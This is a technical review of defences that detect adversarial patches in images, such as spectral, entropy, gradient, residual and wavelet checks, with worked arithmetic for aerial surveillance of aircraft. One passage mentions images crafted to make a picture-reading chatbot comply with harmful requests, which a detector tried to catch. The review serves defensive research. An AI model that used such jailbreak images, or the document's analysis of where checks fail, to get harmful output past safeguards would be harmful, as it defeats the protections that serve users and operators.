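At a perturbation size of 1/255 on ImageNet, the detector could barely distinguish attacked images from clean ones, although the attack still fooled the network 99.9% of the time. At 8/255, it caught nearly every attack but also wrongly flagged 290 of every 1,000 clean images.

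The same group varied the image size in a follow-up, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021). The detector caught 89% of AutoAttack images in a version of ImageNet 32 pixels wide and 96% in one 64 pixels wide, but only about half of the DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images at either size. In one trial, a logistic-regression detector caught 99.7% of the DeepFool images, but its F1 score implies that it also flagged 99.7% of the clean ones.

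A larger image gives the detector more altered pixels if the perturbation covers the whole image, but only more background if a patch stays the same size in pixels.

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the Fourier spectrum with other measurements, describing each image with 51 numbers. Nine come from the spectrum, including the shares of energy at low, middle and high frequencies. Another 39 describe how steeply and in which directions brightness changes. The last three measure edges, texture and distance from a reference set of clean images.

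With a classifier built from many small decision trees, their detector correctly classified 99.5% to 99.85% of test images when trained on the same type of attack. It reached 99.7% for Carlini–Wagner, far above Harder and colleagues' 54.7%. The gap does not show that spectral features have improved, because the images and attack settings may differ and most of the 51 features are not spectral. However, the share of energy at middle frequencies was among the most influential features.

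Yang and colleagues tested FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DAmageNet, a collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet. They also tested images designed to make a chatbot that reads pictures comply with harmful requests. None of these attacks used a patch. Detection accuracy on the chatbot images rose from 86.8% when no pixel could change by more than 16/255 to 98.2% when there was no limit.

They also offer a proof that a straight line can separate clean and attacked images by their features. But the proof draws a new line for each pair of images, which is possible whenever the two images' features differ at all. A usable detector needs one line for all images, so an attack has to shift the features by more than clean images normally vary, which is hard for a small patch to do.

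### How a small patch gets diluted

Suppose that a patch covers 1% of an image and has ten times as much high-frequency energy per pixel as the background. By Parseval's theorem, the total power in a frequency band is proportional to the sum of the squared pixel values that remain after filtering out all other frequencies. Each region therefore contributes according to its area and its energy per pixel. If the clean image has a total of 1, the patched image has

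$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 10 = 1.09$$

The total rises by only 9%. In general, a patch that covers a share $a$ of the image and has $r$ times the background's energy per pixel multiplies the total by $1 + a(r-1)$. The formula ignores a thin strip at the border, where the filter mixes patch and background. If the small patch in the aircraft study also had ten times the background's energy per pixel, it would raise a tile's total by less than 0.1%.

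To see whether an inspector would notice a 9% rise, suppose that high-frequency energy in clean images follows a bell curve on a log scale, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of two. The rise is then 0.12 standard deviations, and an alarm that flags 1% of clean images would flag 1.4% of patched ones. For the alarm to flag half of patched images, the patch would have to cover 45% of the image or have about 400 times the background's energy per pixel.

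A fixed camera would help here, as it would with file size. If the energy of its clean frames varied by only 5%, the same alarm would catch 29% of the patched frames.

A classifier that receives every frequency separately can do better than one that receives only the total, if the patch has a regular pattern. In a 1,000 × 1,000 image whose background has equal energy at all high frequencies, a patch of evenly spaced stripes would concentrate its energy in about 200 of the million coefficients, where the power would be roughly 500 times the background's. However, most patches have irregular patterns that spread their energy over many frequencies. The garment attack AdvTexture uses a repeating tile, but folds in the cloth would blur the peaks.

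The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how the AutoAttack detector would fare with patches. A perturbation that changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ has an average squared change of $\varepsilon^2$. A patch whose pixels vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$ contributes $a\sigma^2$, averaged over the image. The two have equal energy when

$$\varepsilon = \sigma\sqrt{a}$$

For the earlier patch of random greys, $\sigma$ is 0.29 when pasted and about 0.04 when printed and photographed.

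| Patch of random greys | Share of the image | Whole-image perturbation with the same energy |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted | 1% | 7.4/255 |
| Printed and photographed | 1% | 1/255 |
| Pasted | 0.01% | 0.7/255 |

The pasted 1% patch might be detectable, though with many false alarms. On ImageNet, the detector performed close to chance against perturbations at least as strong as the other two. This comparison is rough because a classifier trained on AutoAttack has learned the shape of that attack's spectrum as well as its energy, and because real patches are smoother than random greys.

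### Ordinary scenes with similar spectra

Many harmless things add as much high-frequency energy as a patch. Sensor noise has a flat spectrum, like speckle, and its energy grows with the square of its standard deviation. If noise accounts for most of the fine detail in a photograph of bare concrete, raising its standard deviation by less than 5% adds 9% to the high-frequency energy, as much as the patch does. A change in the light level or the camera's settings could easily raise the noise by that much.

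Fences, brickwork and rows of windows produce sharp peaks in the spectrum because their edges repeat at regular intervals. A patch with a repeating pattern would produce the same kind of peak, and the magnitudes would not show whether the peak came from a patch on a wing or from the perimeter fence. Blur removes fine detail, so a slightly out-of-focus frame with a patch can have less of it than a sharp frame without one.

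Printed clothing can cause false alarms. Zhang and colleagues accept that their wavelet check may wrongly flag a conspicuous T-shirt pattern, but this does not worry them much because their defence only blurs the flagged area and the detector can usually still find the person. An inspector who uses a spectral check to raise an alarm, however, would have to investigate every shirt it flagged.

### Pasted backdoor triggers

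A backdoor trigger is a pattern that an attacker has made a model associate with a chosen label, by adding marked examples to the training data or altering the model's weights. This tampering allows the trigger to be as plain as a white square. An adversarial patch has to work on an untampered model, so its pattern has to be optimised. Both can be local patterns pasted onto a photograph, so results for triggers have some bearing on patches.

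Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, compared the spectra of clean and triggered images. They used the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG applies to small blocks, but applied it to the whole image. All the triggers they examined added high-frequency energy. For a local trigger $T$, the altered image is

$$p = T + \text{mask} \times \text{orig}$$

where the mask blanks out the part of the original image that the trigger replaces. Because the transform is linear, the spectrum of $p$ is the sum of the trigger's spectrum and that of the masked original. Even a plain trigger therefore adds some high frequencies through its border.

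Their CIFAR-10 charts average 10,000 images, which smooths out the differences between scenes. Someone inspecting a single image can't average those differences out, so the detection results are more informative than the charts.

To train a detector without showing it any real triggers, Zeng and colleagues altered clean images themselves. They added white or coloured rectangles, noise and shadows, or blended in a second picture. The detector then caught an average of 98.5% of images with triggers it had never seen. For the white square, the results were:

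| Test images | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged (calculated from accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small everyday photographs | 90.5% | 2% |
| GTSRB, German traffic signs | 92.6% | 12% |
| PubFig, faces of public figures | 96.9% | 1.5% |

The Fourier transform made a large difference. A detector trained on the CIFAR-10 pixels instead of the spectrum caught only 1.4% of the white squares.

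These results are more relevant to patches than the AutoAttack results, but the images are very small. In a 32 × 32 image, a single pixel covers about 0.1% of the area, ten times the share of its tile that the small aircraft patch covered. A trigger of 4 × 4 pixels would cover 1.6%. However, Zeng and colleagues found triggers easier to separate in face images more than 160 pixels wide. That is encouraging for patches that grow with the image, but less so for a small patch in a large aerial frame.

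A change of scene also caused many false alarms. When applied to German traffic signs, the CIFAR-10 detector caught 99.6% of the white squares, but its overall accuracy of 68.2% implies that it flagged 63% of the clean images. Further training on 100 clean and 100 altered traffic-sign images reduced the false-alarm rate to 17%. An inspector would likewise have to train the detector on frames from the airfield, and perhaps retrain it after a change of camera or season.

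Zeng and colleagues then designed a smooth trigger, a faint pattern spread over the whole picture with almost no high frequencies. The tampered model still responded to it 97% of the time. After extra training on this trigger, the detector was 82.5% accurate against it. The attacker could make the trigger smooth because the model learned to respond to it during training, whereas a patch attacker has to find a smooth pattern that already affects the model.

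### One spectrum for each segment

An alternative is to divide the image into regions and compute a spectrum for each. *Frequency based Adversarial Patch Localization*, an intern's project at the American research institute SRI International in the summer of 2023, takes this approach. It divides the image with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that outlines objects and surfaces. It then tests each segment with a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns what one kind of example looks like and flags whatever does not fit.

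The project tried Fourier features and entropy separately, and filled in the flagged segments with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to weaken the attack. A short online abstract describes the detection as robust but gives no detection rates, false-positive rates or list of attacks. The idea is promising, but this preliminary report doesn't show how well it works.

Segmentation could remove most of the dilution. If a segment matches the patch exactly, its energy per pixel shows the full tenfold increase instead of the 9% increase averaged over the whole image. But if the segmentation model includes the patch in the wing's segment, and the patch covers a tenth of that segment, the segment's energy is only 1.9 times that of the plain wing.

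The Fourier transform also requires a rectangular input, but most segments have irregular outlines. Filling the space around a segment with black would add an artificial edge, and cropping to a rectangle inside it would discard pixels. A patch 10 pixels wide has few pixels to lose, and its spectrum would only include frequencies up to five cycles across its width.

False alarms also add up across segments, as they do across tiles. If each clean frame has 50 segments and the check has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, about 39% of clean frames will raise at least one alarm.

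## Do checks that examine small regions work better?

Checks that examine small regions are better than whole-image checks at finding small patches, because the rest of the scene does not dilute the patch's signal. In the most direct comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran one defence with different transforms against AdvPatch, an attack used to hide people from an adversarially trained detector. The detector's AP@0.5 was 88.0% with wavelets, which keep location, and 55.5% with the Fourier transform, the same as with no check. They give few details of the Fourier version, so a better one may be possible.

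Most local checks are the first stage of a defence that finds a suspicious region, blurs it or fills it in, and passes the repaired image to the network. Most of the published results, like those for PAD, therefore show how well the network recovered, not how often the check raises a false alarm.

### Steep changes between neighbouring pixels

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, search for patches by how steeply brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Their method, LGS, starts by computing the gradient magnitude at every pixel:

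$$\lVert \nabla x(a,b) \rVert = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\right)^2}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the horizontal and vertical directions. Total variation adds up the same quantity over a patch, so an attacker who penalises total variation already reduces what LGS measures.

LGS rescales these values so that the flattest point in the image scores 0 and the steepest scores 1. It divides the resulting map into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels, keeps the blocks whose average is above 0.1, and sets the others to zero. It then uses the remaining map, $\bar{g}(x)$, to suppress the suspicious pixels:

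$$T(x) = x \odot \big(1 - \lambda\,\bar{g}(x)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. LGS keeps $\lambda\bar{g}(x)$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 2.3$, a pixel that scores 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel scoring above 0.43 turns black. The method darkens busy areas more than it smooths them, despite its name.

The rescaling makes each block's score depend on the rest of the frame. If the sharpest edge in the frame is a step of 200 brightness levels, a block needs an average step of about 20 levels to count as suspicious, but only 8 if the sharpest edge is 80 levels. Sunlight glinting off a cockpit could therefore raise the threshold for the whole frame and let a faded printed patch go undetected.

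Patch size also matters. The small patch in the aircraft study was 10 pixels across, so it would fill at most 44% of a block. If the rest of the block were smooth, the patch would need an average score of about 0.23 for the block to reach 0.1.

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with LaVAN, an attack that pastes a noise pattern onto a small part of the picture. The table gives the share of images that the classifier labelled correctly, with $\lambda = 2.3$ for LGS. The median filter replaces every pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and total-variation minimisation smooths the whole picture:

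| Defence | No patch | Patch covering 2% | Patch covering 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| LGS | 71.1% | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| Median filter | 70.6% | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| JPEG at quality 30 | 70.0% | 45.0% | 22.0% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 73.9% | 12.8% | 1.0% |

The other three methods process the whole image in the same way, so they cannot suppress the patch strongly without damaging the object the classifier has to recognise. But LGS can suppress a few blocks almost completely. Its accuracy with a 2% patch was nearly the same as with no patch, which suggests that most of the remaining loss in accuracy came from LGS altering ordinary detail. *Local Gradients Smoothing* also reports an adaptive attack, which succeeded 18% of the time against LGS and 88% of the time with no defence.

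The test conditions favoured LGS. Naseer and colleagues placed the LaVAN patches near the edges of the pictures, where darkening a block was unlikely to affect the main object. They also added the patches digitally, so no camera had softened the differences between neighbouring pixels.

### Entropy in a sliding window

In *Jedi*, Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) look for windows with unusually high entropy. They first compared 50 × 50 pixel crops of adversarial patches with crops of ordinary photographs. The patches' mean entropy was higher by roughly 30% or more, although the two ranges overlapped slightly.

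They also tracked entropy while optimising a patch by Brown and colleagues' method. Although the patch started as a uniform image instead of random noise, its entropy quickly rose past the average for photographs and came close to that of random noise. The increase must therefore have come from the optimisation rather than from leftover starting noise.

A window can have high entropy without fine detail. One that brightens smoothly from black to white has nearly the maximum of 8 bits, while a black-and-white checkerboard has only 1. Camera noise also adds entropy. If its standard deviation is 2 brightness levels, plain concrete has about 3 bits and a two-colour patch about 4. An entropy check should therefore find a smooth patch with many shades more easily than a harsh one with two.

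Jedi slides a window over the image and records the entropy at each position, which gives a heat map. It keeps only the positions above a threshold:

$$\text{thr} = \mu_{clean} + (w_{tolerance} + w_{image})\,\sigma_{clean}$$

- $\mu_{clean}$ and $\sigma_{clean}$ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in known clean images.
- $w_{tolerance}$ reflects how many false alarms the defender will accept.
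- $w_{image}$ adjusts the threshold to the entropy of the current image, since a threshold that suits a clear sky will not suit a forest.

For example, suppose clean windows average 5 bits with a standard deviation of 1 bit, and the two weights add to 1.5. The threshold is then 6.5 bits. If the clean values follow a bell curve, 6.7% of clean windows will exceed it, or about 68 of the 1,024 windows in an aerial tile. Thresholding alone would therefore flag almost every tile.

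Jedi discards most of these windows in two further steps. Ordinary high-entropy spots are mostly scattered along edges, so Jedi removes isolated ones. An autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild complete data from an incomplete version, then turns the remaining spots into a solid patch shape. Tarchoun and colleagues trained it on masks showing likely positions, sizes and shapes of patches, so it may get an unusual shape wrong. Finally, Jedi fills the area from its edge inwards with weighted averages of nearby pixels.

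The window size has to suit the patch size. A 10 × 10 patch of pure noise covers only 4% of a 50 × 50 window, and on the noisy concrete in the earlier example it would raise the entropy from about 3.0 to 3.4 bits, far below the threshold. A 10 × 10 window could be filled by the patch, but it contains only 100 pixels, so its entropy cannot exceed $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. Pure noise would average about 6.3 bits, so windows of this size would need a separate threshold. Tarchoun and colleagues chose their window size by testing several.

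They counted a patch as located if a method's mask overlapped it by more than half, using the same measure of overlap as AP@0.5:

| Images and attack | Patches located by Jedi | Patches located by LGS |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, LaVAN | 87.2% | 44.5% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs), Brown and colleagues' patch | 90.7% | 34.3% |
| CASIA (people walking indoors), Thys and colleagues' patch | 93.5% | 57.3% |
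| INRIA Person, naturalistic patch | 38.8% | 73.1% |

Tarchoun and colleagues' main claim is that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average. That matches the average of the first three rows, but the average of all four is 78%. They also write that Jedi handles naturalistic patches about as well as ordinary ones and that LGS does much worse, which is hard to reconcile with the last row.

The background may explain the poor result better than the patch does. Tarchoun and colleagues describe INRIA as an uncontrolled outdoor setting with high entropy and CASIA as a controlled indoor one. With Thys and colleagues' patch, Jedi restored the detector's average precision on CASIA from 39.6% to 88.2%, close to the 91.5% measured without a patch. On INRIA, it raised average precision only from 12.2% to 28.0%, compared with 53.2% without a patch. On an airfield, Jedi should therefore work better over bare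 concrete than along a line of trees.

*Saliuitl* (2025), a later defence, lists reliance on fixed thresholds, including entropy thresholds, among the main weaknesses of existing methods. Jedi adjusts its threshold to each image, but someone still has to choose the weights, and weights that suit one airfield may not suit another.

*SpaNN* (2025) describes a way to use Jedi to detect attacks rather than repair images. The procedure, "Jedi-detect", runs the classifier on the original image and the filled-in version, and reports an attack if the classifications differ. Mistakenly filling in part of a hedge would then raise an alarm only if it changed the classification. An equivalent for aerial surveillance would compare the detector's boxes before and after filling, and alert the operator if an aircraft had a box only after filling. This would miss patches that fail to fool the detector, but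 those patches would not have hidden anything.

Other researchers look for regions with an unusual effect on the network instead of unusual pixels. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) looks for a Grad-CAM "signature" of known person-hiding patches. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the areas that most influenced a network's output. This approach needs access to the network. It can also mistake the main subject of a clean picture for a patch, because the subject normally influences the output most. Naseer and colleagues found this problem with digital watermarking, an older defence that uses a similar map. Watermarking raised accuracy on images with 2% patches from 11.0% to 67.7% but reduced accuracy on clean images from 75.6% to 52.8%.

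### The detail that a denoiser removes

Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, designed their check to alert people. It cleans up the image with a denoiser and examines what the denoiser took out. This is the residual:

$$R(x) = x - g(x;\sigma)$$

Here $g$ is the denoiser and $\sigma$ is an estimate of the noise in the image. A larger $\sigma$ makes the denoiser remove more.

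Suppose a simple denoiser replaced each pair of pixels with their average. Two pixels of concrete with values 118 and 120 would both become 119, leaving residuals of −1 and 1. Two pixels of a speckled patch with values 40 and 200 would both become 120, leaving residuals of −80 and 80. Arvinte and colleagues used a denoiser that works on wavelet sub-bands and shrinks the weakest detail most, because that is the most likely to be noise, so it removes less of a strong pattern than the simple denoiser would. Even so, when they averaged the residuals of 200 attacked images, the patch stood out more strongly than the edges of the pictured objects.

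A small neural network then takes the residual and returns a single score for the image. Its filters slide over the residual and respond to small areas, so the rest of the picture dilutes a patch's effect less than it would in a global check. But an operator can't tell from the score where to look.

Arvinte and colleagues pasted rectangular patches with sides of 4 to 8 pixels into the 32 × 32 pixel photographs of CIFAR-10, covering up to 6.25% of each image. For adversarial examples, they trained the network only on successful PGD patches that changed no pixel by more than 8 or 16 of 255 brightness levels. They added noise of up to 3 levels to some of the clean training images so that the network would learn to ignore ordinary noise.

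They then tested the check on patches of different strengths:

| Largest change to any pixel | Attacks that fooled the classifier | AUC of the check | Clean images flagged when the check finds 95% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 15.89% | 93.38% | 25.75% |
| 16/255 | 25.55% | 98.20% | 6.67% |
| 64/255 | 62.77% | 99.95% | 0.03% |
| Unrestricted | 82.21% | 99.99% | 0.00% |

Weaker attacks were harder to find because they leave most of the original picture in place. A change of up to 8 levels only makes the existing texture slightly rougher, and clean photographs already leave strong residuals at edges. An unrestricted patch replaces the texture completely, often with much larger steps between pixels. Similarly, the check was right 98.55% of the time when the Carlini–Wagner attack could change the patch area freely, but only 85.62% when the attack also tried to keep the change small.

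The weakest patches seldom fooled the classifier. Printed patches are usually unrestricted, but the camera weakens them, so the results in the last row are too optimistic for photographed patches.

Arvinte and colleagues compared their check with one that flags images the classifier labels with low confidence. The confidence check's AUC fell from 88.93% to 46.38% as attacks became stronger, probably because a strong patch makes the classifier give a wrong label with high confidence. The two checks therefore complement each other, and Arvinte and colleagues added a confidence test as a second stage.

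The second stage compares the classifier's two highest logits, the raw scores that it turns into probabilities. If they differ by less than a margin $\kappa$, the check flags the image even when the residual looks normal. With a margin of 3, the top label must be at least $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as the runner-up for the image to pass this stage.

This stage is meant for patches too small to leave much of a residual. Arvinte and colleagues tested an attack that changes only one pixel, which fooled the classifier in 300 of 2,700 attempts. The residual network alone detected about 60% of these 300, and with the second stage added, only two went undetected.

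The results were much worse if the attacker could try the patch in many positions. An image counted as protected only if the check found the patch in every position tried. With $\kappa = 3$, only 8% of images were protected. Raising $\kappa$ to 8 protected about half of the images but increased the false-positive rate to 17%. At that setting, the top label has to be about 3,000 times as probable as the runner-up, and many ordinary photographs fail the test.

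A check can have a high average detection rate and still do badly on this measure. If it finds the patch with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent positions, the chance that it finds the patch at all of them is $p^n$. With $p = 0.98$ and $n = 128$, that is about 8%. Real positions are not independent, since a patch over busy texture is easier to miss than one over clear sky, and an attacker who knows this can place the patch over busy texture.

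Arvinte and colleagues give the example of an attacker who floods a face-tagging service with images from many accounts and needs only one to succeed. In aerial surveillance, the attacker can be at a disadvantage, because a patch that hides a parked aircraft for weeks has to get past the check in every frame.

How well the method would work on large images is also uncertain. The small aircraft patch is slightly larger in pixels than the patches in these tests, so an inspector could check each of the 1,024 windows of 32 × 32 pixels in an aerial tile. If the error rates stayed the same and the windows were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.03% per window would flag about 26% of clean tiles. At 6.67%, the rate for patches limited to 16 levels, a clean tile would produce an average of 68 false alarms.

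### Wavelet thresholds at several scales

Zhang and colleagues' defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), uses fixed rules to find the strong wavelet amplitudes they had measured in patches. It first converts the image to greyscale and splits it into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. Let the top row of a block be $a, b$ and the bottom row $c, d$. The Haar wavelet, the simplest kind, gives one average-like value and three kinds of detail:

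$$A = \tfrac12(a+b+c+d), \qquad D^h = \tfrac12(b+d-a-c)$$

$$D^v = \tfrac12(c+d-a-b), \qquad D^d = \tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

$D^h$ compares the right and left columns, $D^v$ compares the bottom and top rows, and $D^d$ compares the two diagonals. ASD combines the three into one strength:

$$F = \sqrt{(D^h)^2 + (D^v)^2 + (D^d)^2}$$

Take a block from a speckled patch, with black as 0 and white as 1. Its top row is 0.9 and 0.2, and its bottom row is 0.3 and 0.8:

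- $D^h = \tfrac12(0.2 + 0.8 - 0.9 - 0.3) = -0.1$
- $D^v = \tfrac12(0.3 + 0.8 - 0.9 - 0.2) = 0$
- $D^d = \tfrac12(0.9 + 0.8 - 0.2 - 0.3) = 0.6$
- $F = \sqrt{0.01 + 0 + 0.36} \approx 0.61$

$F$ is twice the standard deviation of the four values in a block. A block of concrete with the values 0.50, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 has an $F$ of about 0.02.

ASD then smooths the map of $F$ by averaging each value with its eight neighbours, and marks every place where the result exceeds 0.17. The smoothing keeps isolated specks from being marked. For example, if the speckled block were alone in the concrete, its smoothed value would be only 0.08. A straight edge running through the middle of a column of blocks keeps a third of its strength, so it needs a contrast above 0.51 to be marked. Faint joints in the concrete would not be marked, but a fresh white line on dark tarmac might be.

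To examine coarser detail, ASD repeats the process on the $A$ values, which form an image half as wide and half as high. A plain area of brightness $c$ has an $A$ of $2c$, so brightness values double at each level, and the threshold has to double as well:

$$\theta_i = 2^{\,i-1}\theta, \qquad \theta = 0.17$$

The thresholds for the three levels are therefore 0.17, 0.34 and 0.68. Large stripes that line up with the blocks need the same contrast at every level, a brightness difference of about 43 out of 255, before smoothing starts to matter.

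The wavelet strength of random speckle, by contrast, does not grow from one level to the next. The pasted patch of random greys from the earlier examples would have an $F$ of nearly 0.5, enough to pass the threshold at the first two levels. After printing and photographing, its $F$ would be about 0.06, too low to pass at any level. To find a photographed patch, ASD therefore depends on strong blocks of colour large enough to survive the camera.

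ASD enlarges the three maps to the size of the original image and takes their union, so it masks any pixel that at least one level has marked:

$$M = \bigcup_{i=1}^{3} \mathrm{US}^i(M_i)$$

Here $M_i$ is the map at level $i$, and $\mathrm{US}^i$ doubles the map's size $i$ times. The union includes patterns found at any of the three scales, but also the false alarms from all three. ASD then applies a Gaussian blur to the masked pixels and leaves the others unchanged.

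Blurring can hide small objects that the defence is supposed to reveal, because the outline of a distant person or vehicle can itself exceed the threshold at a coarse level. ASD therefore runs the detector four times, on the original image and on versions masked with one, two and three levels. It then merges the boxes, so an object that disappears from one version can still get a box from another.

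Zhang and colleagues tested ASD on non-adaptive patches, which they had optimised against the undefended detector. AdvPatch reduced that detector's AP@0.5 to 37%. ASD raised it to 83.8%, and adding adversarial training raised it to 93.2%. The mask alone therefore recovered most of the performance, although this test does not show how often the mask covered ordinary surfaces.

In videos of people wearing adversarial clothing, ASD restored AP@0.5 to 85.9% for AdvTexture but only to 19.0% for AdvCaT, a camouflage pattern restricted to four colours. Zhang and colleagues note that the limited colours keep AdvCaT's wavelet amplitudes low. A patch in the muted greys of an aircraft might be harder for ASD to counter for the same reason, provided it could still fool the object detector.

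The wavelet calculation itself takes little time. On a desktop graphics card, one masked version increased the processing time from 22.5 to 23.3 milliseconds per image, while all four took 56.8 milliseconds. The extra time for running all four matters if the check has to run aboard a drone. *PatchBlock* (2026) describes a lightweight defence for embedded devices, the small computers built into cameras, vehicles and other equipment.

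### Learning from examples of patches

A defender can also train a network to recognise patches instead of choosing a measurement and a threshold. In the supplement to their comparison of defences, Zheng and colleagues describe Ad-YOLO, which adds "patch" to the kinds of object a YOLO detector can box. The detector looks for aircraft and patches in one pass, so the check adds very little processing time. It also draws a labelled box around the suspect region, which is convenient for an operator.

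NAPGuard (2024) uses a separate network to detect patches, especially naturalistic ones. Its developers built a collection of patched images and trained detectors on it. During training, they aligned the high-frequency features of different patches, which encourages the network to rely on the adversarial pattern more than on the dog or flower that the patch resembles. Zheng and colleagues found that naturalistic patches have about as much high-frequency content as ordinary ones, so a network may be able to learn the fine pattern even when the patch looks harmless.

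A learned check can combine many clues, including colour, shape and texture, that would be hard to write as a formula. It can also fail on patches unlike those in its training images, and Zheng and colleagues give this as the reason naturalistic patches get past many defences. Entropy and gradient thresholds do not need example patches, although Jedi's autoencoder does. An airfield operator would also have trouble finding suitable training images, since most patch collections show people, streets and everyday objects from the ground.

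### Searching near faint detections

*Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Wang, Ni and colleagues, concentrates on three kinds of patch that earlier checks handle badly. Tiny patches barely change the image's statistics, irregular patches have outlines that merge with edges in the background, and background-matching patches share the colours and textures around them. To handle all three, their method, APEX, first selects the parts of the image to examine more closely.

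APEX takes the regions it checks from the detector itself. A detector normally discards every box with a confidence below about 0.5, so an attack that hides an object only has to lower the confidence of the object's box below that threshold. Wang and colleagues argue that existing attacks cannot bring the confidence close to zero, so APEX collects boxes with scores of around 0.1 or lower. It then merges overlapping boxes and crops the image to each remaining box.

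Checking only an object's box dilutes the patch's signal much less. The small patch in the aircraft study covers about 1% of the aircraft's box, so it would be as easy to find there as the 1% patch in the earlier Fourier example, whereas it is almost undetectable in the full tile. Cutting the whole image into tiles would also help, but most tiles would contain nothing worth checking.

APEX then makes two heat maps of each crop. For the first, it blurs the crop and measures local entropy and mutual information, which PAD also uses to compare a region with its surroundings. Blurring removes the fine texture of grass or gravel but tends to leave the strong colour blocks of a patch. This should suit photographed patches, which have already lost much of their fine detail. For the second map, APEX searches for boundaries by measuring how abruptly the brightness gradient changes at several scales.

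APEX combines the two maps, applies a threshold and cleans up the result to mark a suspicious area. It also divides the image into segments with the Segment Anything Model and selects those that sufficiently overlap the suspicious area. The segments accurately outline even an irregular patch, which Jedi's autoencoder might force into a more familiar shape. An image generator then fills in the selected area.

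In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a heat map of the whole image marked harmless areas and missed the tiny patches, while separate maps of five cropped boxes revealed every patch. They tested APEX on eight attacks and five detectors, including patches for infrared cameras, and report that it found patches more reliably than earlier defences, with few false positives. APEX needs no training on patches, but it depends on large pretrained networks, which would be demanding to run on a drone.

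APEX's main weakness for surveillance is its first step. If the detector gives an aircraft no box even at a confidence threshold of 0.1, APEX never examines that part of the frame. Adhikari and colleagues' attack minimises the highest objectness score anywhere in the image, so it works against the low-confidence boxes that APEX needs.

Physical tests give some reason to expect that faint boxes would remain. If a car's normal objectness score were 0.9, the printed patches in Woo and Lee's 40-metre tests would have reduced it to an average of between 0.18 and 0.31, low enough to hide the car at the usual threshold but high enough for APEX to crop it. The score would be lower in some frames, and a pasted patch can be stronger than a printed one, so an inspector could not rely on APEX to examine every hidden aircraft. Running one of the simpler window checks over the rest of the frame would examine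 the areas APEX skips, but it would also cause more false alarms.

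## How do the checks compare on the same attacks, and how many false alarms would they raise?

In the largest test on the same attacks, three very different defences (NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard) performed almost equally, and the entropy check Jedi did much worse. The test measured how well a person detector recovered, which is a poor guide to how often a check would interrupt an operator with a false alarm. Because patches are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate would produce thousands of false alerts, far outnumbering the real detections.

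### Testing the defences on the same patches

Zheng and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier researchers had each chosen their own patches, positions and settings. They ran 13 attacks against 11 object detectors. Some attacks covered only one or two detectors, so there were 94 patches in total. They pasted each patch into 1,000 images from INRIA Person and MS COCO. Most patches were meant to hide people, and every labelled person in those images had one on them. The attacker had full access to the detector but did not account for the defence.

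Nine of the 11 defences faced all the hiding attacks. NutNet, the overall winner, is a network that has learned to rebuild blocks of clean images. It rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly, and it masks the blocks where its errors are large. The table gives AP@0.5 for people, with the averages taken over all attacks and detectors:

| Defence | What it looks for | Average AP with patches | Lowest AP with patches | AP on clean images |
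|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74 | – | 92.70 |
| NutNet | Blocks it cannot rebuild | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 |
| PAD | Recompression error and mutual information | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 |
| NAPGuard | Patterns learned from example patches | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 |
| LGS | Steep changes between pixels | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 |
| Ad-YOLO | Patterns learned from example patches | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 |
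| SAC | Patterns learned from example patches | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 |
| Jedi | High local entropy | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong signals inside the detector | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 |
| DIFFender | Regions an image generator would draw differently | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 |

The patches lowered the undefended detectors' AP by 62 points. NutNet recovered about 74% of that loss, LGS 66% and Jedi 45%. The top three averages are too close for their order to mean much, but NutNet had the best worst-case result.

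LGS did well for such a simple method, but Zheng and colleagues tested a modified version. Most attackers now penalise total variation, so LGS's usual suppression of steep changes no longer removes a patch effectively. Zheng and colleagues instead filled in the regions that LGS had marked, as they did for the other defences, so the score measures how well LGS finds patches rather than how well the original method works.

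Detectors also differ in ways the averages don't show. YOLOv7 resisted the patches fairly well without a defence, with an average AP of 65.14. Adding NutNet lowered this to 63.66 and lowered AP on clean images from 95.58 to 87.20. A defence that ranks first in the table can therefore make a particular detector worse, so anyone choosing one would have to test it with the detector it is meant to protect.

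Some of the options are too slow. PAD took around 30 seconds per image, and a drone filming at 30 frames a second would record another 900 frames in that time. NutNet took 71 milliseconds.

The other two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified, meaning they have a mathematical guarantee that holds if the attacker stays within limits such as a maximum number of patches. Zheng and colleagues tested them within those limits on one attack, T-SEA. With a single patch and the detector YOLOv3, AP was only about 69 with either certified defence, compared with about 87 with PAD, NAPGuard or NutNet.

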